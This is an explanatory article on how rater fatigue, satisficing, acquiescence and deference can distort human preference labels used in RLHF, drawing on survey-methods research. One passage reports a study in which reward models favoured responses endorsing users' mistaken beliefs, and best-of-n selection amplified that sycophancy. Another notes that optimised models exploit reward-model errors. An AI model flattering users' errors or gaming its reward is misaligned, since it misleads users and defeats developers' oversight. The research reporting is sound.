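# Telling genuine agreement from fatigue and acquiescence in human preference data

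## What a preference label records and how it can mislead

Preference data record which of two outputs from an AI model a person judged to be better. Companies that build language models train them on these data and also use the data to rank models against each other. The raters who make the judgements may be contractors, crowdworkers or ordinary users of a product. Each judgement usually produces a single preference label, which marks one output as the winner. A rater who read both outputs carefully can produce the same label as a rater near the end of a long shift who picked whichever output was worded more confidently.

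Survey researchers learned long before AI developers did that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. How much this matters depends on how training uses the labels.

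### From a choice to a training signal

The standard use of preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters would probably prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. They then show raters pairs of outputs for the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, on the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers collect comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook of the same title, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

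Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The label would be the same whether the rater knew that Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma or simply thought the longer reply looked more responsible.

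Many interfaces record how strongly a rater prefers one output over the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie, so a rater who sees no difference must still favor one output. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before they train the reward model, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The chosen output may also be wrong, only less so than the rejected one.

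The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A and r(B) for the score of output B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The formula can also convert a win rate into a score difference. An output that wins 60% of its comparisons with another must score higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. During training, developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only the differences between scores matter, adding the same amount to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, as Liu and colleagues point out.

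The last stage rewards the language model for high-scoring outputs and penalises it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a strongly optimised language model will exploit its mistakes. Those mistakes may well begin with the labels. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists what the single score has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the rater's psychology and the interface. Lambert also cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choosing something is not the same as preferring it.

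### Two meanings of agreement

"Agreement" has two senses in this field. A rater can agree with an output, by accepting its claims or approving of it, and raters can agree with each other, by giving the same item the same label. Developers often treat agreement between raters as evidence of quality, but raters who all approve the same wrong answer without checking it agree in both senses.

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters match. It overstates reliability when one label is much more common than the other, and statisticians therefore subtract the matches that chance alone would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, gives the formula for the best known of them, Cohen's kappa:

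kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each call 80% of outputs acceptable. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would match on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they match on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

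Neither measure shows that a label is valid, meaning that it captures what the developers wanted to measure. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of using bathroom scales to find out your height. Repeated readings make the result more reliable, but the scales still measure weight. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on data labelling in education, notes that team members can agree perfectly because they share a misconception. James cites evidence that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can also raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, since it may come from careless raters or from a question that has no single answer.

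Asking the same rater twice helps somewhat. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) propose comparing agreement between raters with each rater's consistency over time. If raters are consistent individually but disagree with each other, they probably hold different perspectives. If they agree with each other but not with their own earlier answers, the authors suspect systematic error. But raters who always choose the more confident output would be both consistent and unanimous, so this method would classify their labels as coming from straightforward items of good quality.

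### Satisficing, fatigue, acquiescence and deference

Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to move on, without the effort the question requires. A rater who satisfices still needs some rule for choosing, and the effect on the data depends on that rule. Always clicking the left-hand output adds only noise if the developers shuffle the positions, but going by length biases every comparison towards the longer output. Lambert's list of known biases in preference data includes one in which the opening of an output disproportionately influences the choice. Raters who stop reading early would produce that pattern, though it could have other causes.

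Fatigue is a decline in effort or care caused by a long or repetitive task. It differs from satisficing mostly in timing. A rater paid per item may satisfice from the first item, whereas fatigue should appear as a change over the session. James cites research in which long sessions without breaks made responses more variable. More variable labels weaken the preference signal without biasing it, but a tired rater who falls back on a shortcut, such as judging responses by their length, also biases it.

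Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever is put forward, regardless of its content. It most directly affects interfaces that show one output and ask for a score or a thumbs up. A choice between two outputs gives raters no particular option to agree with, unless the interface recommends one. If a rater raises every output's score by the same amount, the increase cancels out when developers compare scores. It no longer cancels out once scores pile up at the top of the scale, or if raters acquiesce more to some outputs than to others.

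Deference means accepting an output or suggestion because it seems authoritative, without checking it. It favours the response that sounds more certain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias", a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data, and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. The four causes overlap in practice. For example, a tired rater has an extra reason to defer, because checking a claim takes effort.

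Raters can also disagree because they hold different values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives two examples: a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds wordy, and a cautious answer that suits a safety-critical setting but is irritating in casual conversation. Raters who differ in this way could explain their choices and would probably make the same ones the next day. Their disagreement shows what people want, and James recommends that researchers preserve it in subjective tasks. Standard reward modelling cannot represent it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that RLHF assumes one reward function for everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares Bradley–Terry training to a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for weighing some people's preferences against others', and adds that direct preference optimisation,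 which does without a separate reward model, has the same problem. A 60–40 split produces a reward gap of 0.41 whether it comes from settled differences in values or from slips of attention.

### How automatic labels reverse a result

Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a wrong one written in a more confident tone, and attentive raters favour the accurate answer 60 to 40. If 30% of the labels go automatically to the confident answer because some raters defer to its tone, the accurate answer can win only among the remaining 70%. Its share falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so it loses overall. The two answers tie when one label in six is automatic. If 60% of labels are automatic, the accurate answer gets 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%.

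Agreement between raters does not reveal this problem. Two independent raters match when both choose the accurate answer or both choose the confident one, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time among attentive raters. With 30% automatic labels, agreement is 51%, even though the winner has changed. With 60%, it rises to about 64%. Correcting for chance does not help. Across many such pairs with shuffled positions, chance agreement on "left" or "right" is 50%, so kappa rises from 0.04 with no automatic labels to 0.27 with 60%.

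Raters who flip a coin do much less harm. If 30% of labels are coin flips, the accurate answer's share falls from 60% to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57%. If 60% are coin flips, it falls to 54%. The accurate answer loses its lead completely only when every label is a coin flip. However, developers need roughly six times as many labels to establish the lead with the same certainty when the share is 54% as when it is 60%.

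| Labels | Accurate answer's share | Its lead in reward score | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attentive | 60% | +0.41 | 52% |
| 30% automatic, to the confident answer | 42% | −0.32 | 51% |
| 60% automatic, to the confident answer | 24% | −1.15 | 64% |
| 30% coin flips | 57% | +0.28 | 51% |
| 60% coin flips | 54% | +0.16 | 50% |

Counting more labels of the same kind cannot undo the reversal, because the count gives only one number and there are two unknowns, how attentive raters split and what share of labels is automatic. A share of 42% could come from attentive raters who split 60 to 40 with 30% of labels automatic, from attentive raters who split 84 to 16 with half the labels automatic, or from a fully attentive group, 58% of whom prefer the confident answer. Any correction needs further evidence about the raters or the items.

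Unlike most real data, the example spreads errors evenly. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), error in preference datasets typically depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. An overall error rate that looks tolerable may therefore hide a much higher rate on those prompts.

### What training does with random and directional error

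The coin flips are random error, but the automatic labels are directional error, which collecting more labels does not cancel because the errors all lean the same way. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta showed how a learning system responds to each. They used simulated data, so they knew the true label of every item. They corrupted 3,000 labels to imitate a human coder's mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 of them, and tested it on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted and the true labels. When the mistakes were random, the network scored better against the true labels, because the mistakes contained no pattern for it to learn. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy exceeded its real accuracy. Researchers often took a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee of usable data, but where the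 true relationship was weak, scores could be inflated even when kappa was above 0.8.

Reward models are similarly tolerant of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models rank answers correctly. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757. The score fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random. In the same experiments, a systematic shift in the labels also did little harm, with scores between 0.808 and 0.846. Systematic error does not always do much harm, because its effect depends on whether it changes which answers rank higher.

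Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out the algebra for a case where it does. If a share f of labels comes from raters whose state moves their probability of choosing an output by δ, the overall probability moves by f × δ, regardless of the number of raters. In the example above, f is 0.3 and δ is −0.6, which takes 60% down to 42%. In their milder example, a shift of 15 points in a fifth of labels turns an even split into 53 to 47 and increases the reward gap by about 0.12. The last stage of training can amplify this effect. In the ideal solution, a change in the gap multiplies the odds of producing one output over the other by e^(change/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. With λ at 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured output by about 3.3.

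Large workforces offer less protection than their size suggests. Raters at the same vendor share schedules, instructions and material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average tilt, but it makes the tilt harder to measure. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters. The researchers' account of strained raters is also a hypothesis, and they have no direct evidence that strain has altered any preference dataset.

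Firmer evidence shows that reward models have such biases and that optimisation amplifies them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates increased endorsement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced endorsement on the others.

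The experiment does not show what the raters behind those reward models were doing. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some may have favoured the response that felt more supportive, and that others may have shared the user's mistake. Raters who shared the mistake would skew the labels towards it even if they were rested, careful and sincere.

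## Survey respondents who agree with a statement and its opposite

Raters who sincerely share a mistake can produce the same labels as raters who accept whatever they read. Survey researchers faced the same ambiguity when they asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and they partly resolved it by also asking about the opposite statement. A respondent with a settled opinion should accept one and reject the other, so a respondent who accepts both is answering on some other basis.

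### Two versions of the test

Researchers usually divide a sample at random and give one half a statement and the other half its opposite. Random assignment makes the halves alike apart from chance, so the share who agree with the statement should match the share who disagree with its opposite. In a well-known experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some respondents whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others the reverse. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame, but only 43.2% disagreed that social conditions were. A pollster would have found a majority blaming individuals with the first wording but not with the second.

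Researchers can instead give both statements to the same people. The psychologist Douglas Jackson did this with a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes and a version with every statement reversed. People who agreed with more of the original statements also tended to agree with more of the reversed ones, although people answering based on content should have agreed with one set and rejected the other.

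Splitting the sample measures the size of the effect but cannot identify which respondents cause it. Asking everyone both questions can, provided they do not remember their first answer and adjust the second to fit. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) cite research suggesting that respondents need at least 20 minutes between related questions to forget their first answer. Their own experiments left about an hour between the questions.

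### Working back to an opinion

Suppose 60% of one half agree with a statement and 55% of the other half agree with its opposite. The total is 115%, when people who answered by content would give exactly 100%. The simplest model that explains the excess has a share c of people who agree with anything. Everyone else answers by content, and a share p of them support the original statement. Then

c + (1 − c) × p = 0.60

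c + (1 − c) × (1 − p) = 0.55.

Adding the two lines gives 1 + c = 1.15, so 15% of people always agree. Substituting c = 0.15 into the first line gives p = 0.45/0.85, or about 53%. If everyone in the crime experiment either agreed or disagreed, the same steps imply that 16% of people always agree and 52% of the others blamed individuals.

The model assumes that the statements are exact opposites, that people who always agree are equally common in both halves, that nobody answers "don't know", and that nobody would disagree with both statements. Without the last assumption, the 15% excess is the share who would agree with both minus the share who would disagree with both. If 10% would disagree with both, then 25% would agree with both, and support among the remaining 65% is 35/65, or 54%. This barely changes the estimate of opinion but raises the estimate of acquiescence by ten points. In the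 crime experiment, people who blamed individuals and social conditions equally had good reason to reject both statements, so the 16% estimate may well be too low.

The figure of 53% applies only to people who answered based on the statement's content. The 15% who always agree may have opinions too, but the calculation doesn't measure those opinions. If all of the 15% really supported the statement, true support would be 60%, and if none did, it would be 45%.

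### Rumours, panels and question formats

The effect has also appeared on a topic other than crime. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, compared an agree/disagree statement about women in politics with a question that set out both sides, and the wording changed the answers. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes a 1982 repeat that generally found the same effect.

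A much larger set of tests comes from research on conspiracy theories, where researchers often ask people whether a rumour is true. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, first published in 2023 and later corrected, Hill and Roberts (2025) wrote opposite versions of 53 questions and assigned them at random in surveys in the United States and China. Nearly every belief looked more common when agreeing meant endorsing it. One question was about a true event, the FBI director's letter to Congress in October 2016 about newly found Clinton emails. When the question affirmed the event, 64% of respondents endorsed it, but when the question denied it, only 22% rejected the denial. Hill and Roberts counted "not sure" as non-endorsement, so the 42-point gap also includes people who would accept the affirmative version but answer "not sure"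 to the negative one, and it is not an estimate of how many people always agree.

The size of the effect depends heavily on who answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) repeated part of the study in August 2025. On the original online platform, wording shifted endorsement by about 12 percentage points on average, close to the original 15. On a panel with better-quality respondents, the shift was 5 points. The original platform must have had more people who leaned towards "true", because random clicking produces as many disagreements as agreements and so cannot explain the difference.

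Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as older research had found. Cruz and colleagues then noticed that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for "none of the above" that the analysis had treated as a number. Once Hill and Roberts removed those values, the relationship reversed, and people claiming postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce most. This pattern reappeared on the original platform but not on the better panel. Cruz and colleagues concluded that it came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their degrees. A weaker version of the pattern remained even among people who passed every attention check.

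Saris and colleagues tested a different remedy, which was to stop asking people to agree. An item-specific question offers answers on the scale that interests the researcher. Instead of asking whether people agree that doctors usually discuss treatments with patients, it asks how often doctors do so, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". In the European Social Survey, respondents answered questions on the same topics in two formats during one interview. The researchers then estimated the quality of each format, defined as

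quality = reliability × validity.

Reliability is the share of variation in the answers that is not random. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's opinions rather than from how they use the format. Quality is therefore the share of all variation that reflects their opinions.

| Topic | Countries | Item-specific quality | Agree/disagree quality |
|---|---|---|---|
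| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually"; 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| Which immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.85–0.89; 0.76–0.77 when asked again later | 0.48–0.51 with five points; 0.44–0.47 with seven |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.44–0.47 with five points; 0.21–0.32 with eleven |

On one immigration question, the five-point agree/disagree version had a reliability of 0.92, slightly better than the item-specific version's 0.89, but its validity was only 0.55. Respondents answered consistently, but much of that consistency came from how they used the scale rather than from their opinions about immigration. The item-specific format did fail on one question, which asked how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients. Its quality there was 0.21, and Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents did not know the answer.

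These experiments do not isolate acquiescence. Some respondents may take "strongly disagree" to mean that the opposite is true, while others may use it to show that they are sure, and a consistent difference of this kind would also lower validity. Other researchers doubt that item-specific answers work as well as these figures suggest. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) finds little evidence that they improve data quality, and the University of Wisconsin Survey Center (UWSC) describes the evidence as more mixed than one might expect.

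### Why people agree with both

The social psychologist Jon Krosnick, a co-author of the European study, attributes much acquiescence to satisficing. When people test an idea, they tend to look for evidence in its favour before evidence against it. A respondent who is asked whether social conditions cause crime may think of a deprived neighbourhood and agree without looking further. Asked the opposite question, the same person might think of a ruthless criminal and agree again. A respondent who makes even less effort may skip the search and give whichever answer seems most acceptable. The gap between the two panels fits this account, since the weaker one had more careless respondents. However, Hill and Roberts still found the bias in questions where people earned money for correct answers, so low motivation is probably not the whole cause.

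Politeness may also explain acquiescence. Agreeing is usually easier in conversation, and respondents may assume that the researchers believe the statements they wrote. Some studies found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, who might feel more pressure to defer, but several others did not. The bias also appears in online surveys, where there is no interviewer to please. Cruz and colleagues tested a related idea, that educated respondents half-remember political events and defer to the researchers on the details, but found no link between acquiescence and political knowledge.

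Some people may have a stable habit of agreeing. If so, how readily they agree on one topic should predict how readily they agree on an unrelated one. Jackson's result and the low validity of agree/disagree scales both suggest such a habit, although neither rules out satisficing by people who are careless throughout a questionnaire. The habit cannot be equally strong everywhere, because *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), which pools the results of its own surveys, finds that the size of the bias varies with both the sample and the subject of the questions.

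Better pay or shorter tasks might reduce satisficing, but they would do little about a lifelong habit of agreeing. Researchers would have to estimate that habit's effect on each person's answers and remove it.

The remaining possibility is that people misunderstand the reversed statement. They may overlook the word "not", or the two statements may not be true opposites. Saris and colleagues point out that a person who is always happy could reasonably disagree with "I am generally a happy person". Misreading does happen, but when few people hold a belief, it would produce a different pattern from acquiescence. Suppose 20% believe a rumour and one person in ten misses the "not" in its denial. The careful believers reject the denial, and so do the careless disbelievers, who mistake it for the rumour. Apparent belief is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%, higher than the 20% who endorse the rumour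 directly. Acquiescence makes belief look lower in the negated version, and Hill and Roberts nearly always found this, even for unpopular rumours, so misreading can't account for most of their result. The bias was also no smaller when the two versions differed only by a "not" than when the rewording was looser.

### Balanced scales and a separate factor for agreeing

In a balanced scale, half the statements favour the attitude being measured and half oppose it. Researchers reverse the scores on the opposing half before adding everything up, so a person who agrees with every statement gains as much on one half as they lose on the other. Hernández-Dorado, Vigil-Colet and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Correcting for Acquiescence Increasing the External Validity of Personality Test Scores?* that most statistical corrections for acquiescence depend on a balanced scale.

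The correction that Jaak Billiet and McKee McClendon proposed in 2000 treats the tendency to agree as something to measure in its own right. In simplified form, with answers measured from the neutral point of the scale, their model is

answer to a favouring statement = opinion + tendency to agree + random error

answer to an opposing statement = −opinion + tendency to agree + random error.

When a person responds to a statement and its opposite, half the difference between the two answers estimates their opinion, and half the sum estimates their tendency to agree. A person who answers "agree" (+1) to both gets an opinion score of 0 and an agreement score of +1. With several statements on two unrelated topics, researchers can check whether a single agreement factor fits the answers on both, as it should if the tendency depends on the person and not the topic. They normally assume that this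 factor shifts all of a person's answers by the same amount and is unrelated to the person's opinions.

Saris and colleagues object that reversed statements introduce their own errors. Disagreeing with a negative statement takes more mental work than agreeing with a positive one, and in their study of doctors, statements with "rarely" had a reliability of about 0.45, compared with 0.59 for statements with "usually". They expect the extra effort to tire respondents and make later answers worse. They also argue that balancing statements with their reversals moves people who agree with everything to the middle of the scale, when there is no reason to think they belong there.

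This second objection also applies to simpler corrections. Hill and Roberts propose averaging the two versions of a question, which assumes that acquiescence raises measured support in one version as much as it lowers it in the other. In the 60/55 example, 60% support the statement directly and 45% reject its opposite, so the average is 52.5%, which counts half of the people who always agree as supporters. This is close to the earlier 53% only because opinion was nearly even. If 30% endorsed a rumour directly and 10% rejected its denial, with no "not sure" answers, the average would be 20%, but the share among people who answered by content would be 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. Hill and Roberts advise researchers to report both versions alongside any corrected figure.

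Estimates of how two attitudes are related are even more sensitive to the method. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* reports 160 tests in which the tendency to agree could badly distort the relationship, and sometimes reverse its direction. The estimates changed with both the balance of the scale and the statistical model.

### What carries over to judging AI outputs

These percentages do not apply directly to pairwise preference labels, because an annotator choosing between two outputs has nothing to agree with unless the interface suggests an answer. The closest equivalent in pairwise labeling is a habit of choosing the output on one side of the screen.

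Yes/no questions about a single output are much closer to the survey case. A developer could ask half the raters whether every claim in an answer is correct, and the other half whether the answer contains an incorrect claim. If 85% said yes to the first question and 30% to the second, the calculation would estimate that 15% of raters agree automatically and that 82% of the others judge the answer correct. This estimate would be less secure than in an opinion survey because a question about errors may prompt raters to look harder for them, so a difference in answers could reflect both acquiescence and a change in effort.

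Acquiescence can change the ranking of outputs when raters agree more readily with material they cannot judge. Suppose attentive raters approve a simple answer 70% of the time and a technical one 60% of the time. If 10% of raters automatically approve the simple answer, its approval rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 73%. If 40% automatically approve the technical answer, its rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%, which puts it above the answer attentive raters prefer. Hill and Roberts found that acquiescence bias was generally larger in China than in the United States, perhaps because many of the rumours in their study concerned American politics and were unfamiliar to Chinese respondents.

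Language models may be poor substitutes for people when testing which questions invite acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to acquiesce, using five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, and nine classification tasks in English, German and Polish. Each question appeared in a neutral form, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", and in several yes/no forms, including "do you agree" and "do you disagree" that the clause is valid. Acquiescence would have made "yes" more common than the matching neutral answer. In English, changing the neutral choice to a plain yes/no question instead made the negative answer 31% to 203% more common, depending on the model. GPT-4o's negative answers rose from 1,265 to 2,145, out of 3,394. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

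Braun interprets the English results as a bias towards the word "no", whatever it implies. His main evidence is that four of the five models said "no" to the "do you disagree" question more often than they chose the negative option in the neutral form. But "no" to that question means that the clause is valid, and all five models said "no" less often than they chose "valid" or its equivalent in the neutral form. His counts are therefore also consistent with a shift towards the negative judgement under every wording. Part of that shift could come from the neutral prompt, which listed the positive option first. Under either interpretation, the models did not show the human tendency to agree. All the texts came from legal documents, and Braun tried only one prompt for each wording.

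Newer models also differ in whether they favour "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions about whether one statement follows from another, such as whether someone who is "probably" coming "might" come. Most of the models favoured one answer regardless of the logic. A model's response to a survey question therefore can't be used to predict how much people will acquiesce to it, and a model that grades outputs with yes/no answers may add its own bias.

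Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" was correct and one on questions where "no" was. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, even if "yes" is correct 90% of the time. Only 9 of the 29 models scored better than chance. The same measure would work for human raters on items with known answers, where a rater who approves everything can still have high overall accuracy.

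## Fatigue in long surveys and in a labelling campaign

A habit of agreeing affects a person's answers from the first question, whereas fatigue takes time to build and so should appear as a difference between early and late answers. Comparing the start of a questionnaire with its end cannot isolate the effect of fatigue, because the later questions are usually about something else. Researchers therefore randomise a question's position, so that some people answer it early and others late.

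### Asking the same question later

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, shuffled blocks of related questions in a web survey. People who reached a block late answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions and gave more uniform answers than people who reached it early. These are signs of lower effort, but practice also makes people faster, and none of the signs proves that an answer was wrong. Galesic and Bosnjak also varied the announced length, and 75% of people started the survey when told it would take 10 minutes, compared with 62% when told 30 (reported in Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, *Surely Shorter is Better?*, 2025).

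Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, measured what tired respondents leave out. They interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, mostly women, in sessions that averaged about two and a half hours. Everyone was first asked about their household and its farm, then three groups of questions in one of six orders, chosen at random. The same question could therefore come about half an hour later for some people than for others. The researchers compared people who received different orders, because comparing long interviews with short ones would have been misleading. A household that grows many crops has a longer interview and also differs from its neighbours in other ways.

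When people listed items from memory, such as gifts of money they had made, an extra hour of interviewing reduced the number of items by 26% to 64% in four of five categories. The loss was smaller when the interviewer read out a fixed list. For each food on the list, an extra hour lowered the chance of a "yes" by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 20%. Reported spending on food fell by 25%. Savings, loans and durable goods showed no clear decline. The hourly figures are extrapolated from smaller delays, so delaying a question by half an hour would have about half the effect.

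In interviews where a "yes" often leads to follow-up questions and a "no" ends the topic, tired respondents drift towards "no", whereas acquiescent respondents drift towards "yes". Fatigue pushes people towards whichever answer takes the least effort, and that depends on the task.

Jeong and colleagues tried to find out whether people were skipping on purpose. Some of the respondents also took part in phone surveys every two months, and the researchers began to shuffle the order of those questions only after many rounds, when respondents should have known that "no" shortened the call. If respondents were using that knowledge, they would have done so from the start of each call, and the position of a question would not have mattered. It still mattered, which suggests that mental effort wears people down. However, people also left out more livestock later in the long interviews, which suggests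 that some skipping was deliberate, since few farmers forget that they own livestock. The researchers suspect that both fatigue and deliberate skipping played a part.

Results from other experiments differ on how common the effect is. Jeong and colleagues cite a phone survey in Ethiopia in which a 15-minute delay reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8% to 17%, but also a study of farmers in western Kenya that found no effect of question order. Hanson and colleagues found little harm from length in Austria. They sent 2,000 households a questionnaire with 182 questions and another 2,000 a version with 274. Of the questions that appeared in both versions, people skipped an average of 3.2 in the short one and 3.4 in the long one. Both versions included 21 items about people's values near the end, and the answers were just as varied in the long version.

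Who took part may explain the Austrian result. The response rate was 34% for the long version and 38% for the short one, so the people most likely to tire may have declined. People who fill in a form at home can also set their own pace, which is harder with an interviewer in the room.

### Thirty choices in a row

Neither kind of survey is much like preference labelling, in which a rater makes the same sort of choice again and again. Political scientists tested that format in 2015 by asking 4,921 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to choose between two hypothetical presidential candidates 30 times. Each pair appeared in a table of 4 to 20 attributes, always including education and party. The researchers set the details at random.

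Inattention can be measured because the candidates' details are assigned at random. If people click without reading, a candidate's party can't affect their choices. When a share s of choices becomes random, the effect of every attribute shrinks to (1 − s) times its former size. Party changed a candidate's chance of winning by 26 percentage points in the first task, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. For education, the figures were 19, 15 and 14. If random clicking caused the whole decline between the second task and the thirtieth, about 2% of choices would have become random by the party figures and 8% by the education figures. The largest drop came after a single task, which is too early for fatigue. The effects were similarly stable among a further 1,613 people from another online panel.

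Tired respondents could also use party as a shortcut, reading only that row of the table. The effect of party would then stay intact, but if many people had done this, the other attributes would have lost their influence. The researchers found that the effects of age, military service and policy positions held up too, so it is unlikely that respondents generally fell back on party labels.

Older evidence points the other way. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys in which people chose between two answers. People tended to favour the answer they heard last, and did so more often when the question came after many others or when the question or answers were hard to understand. The late questions may have differed from the early ones in other respects, but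 the result shows how a forced choice can deteriorate when respondents, who cannot default to "no", choose by position instead.

Features of the tasks probably explain much of the difference. Respondents comparing candidates had everything they needed on the screen, while people interviewed in Liberia and Malawi had to search their memories. Selecting either candidate took the same time, and neither choice shortened the survey. The candidate experiment also ended after 30 tables, for which workers earned $1.25, and concerned a subject most Americans know. The researchers warned that fatigue might set in sooner if people had to compare complicated policy proposals.

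Comparing two AI outputs has the same format as the candidate experiment but can take far more work. The outputs may run to several pages, and a careful rater may have to check a calculation or look up a claim. The amount to read in each choice can strain raters separately from the number of choices. The same political scientists, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, studied this separately in *Beyond the breaking point?*, which varied the number of attributes in choices between Senate candidates and between hotel rooms. Results from thirty easy choices are therefore weak evidence of how well a rater will handle the two-hundredth comparison of two long technical answers.

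Evidence from longer periods of paid work is also fairly reassuring. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowdworkers who described images, answered questions about them or verified other people's work. Their accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5% over their whole time on the task, too small a change to distinguish from chance. They also got faster with practice, and severe satisficing was rare. But crowdworkers can stop when they feel tired, and the researchers suggest that many did. A rater with a fixed shift or a daily quota has less freedom to stop.

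### Three raters and 3,565 tweets

A recent labelling project seems at first to show the decline that mostly did not appear in these experiments. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. The students trained on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then worked through seven batches of 500. They labelled each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate.

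Abdulmumin and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement with a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, here one in five. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means that two raters matched on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. The steepest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent. A developer who saw only that number would have missed the decline, and they recommend reporting agreement for every batch.

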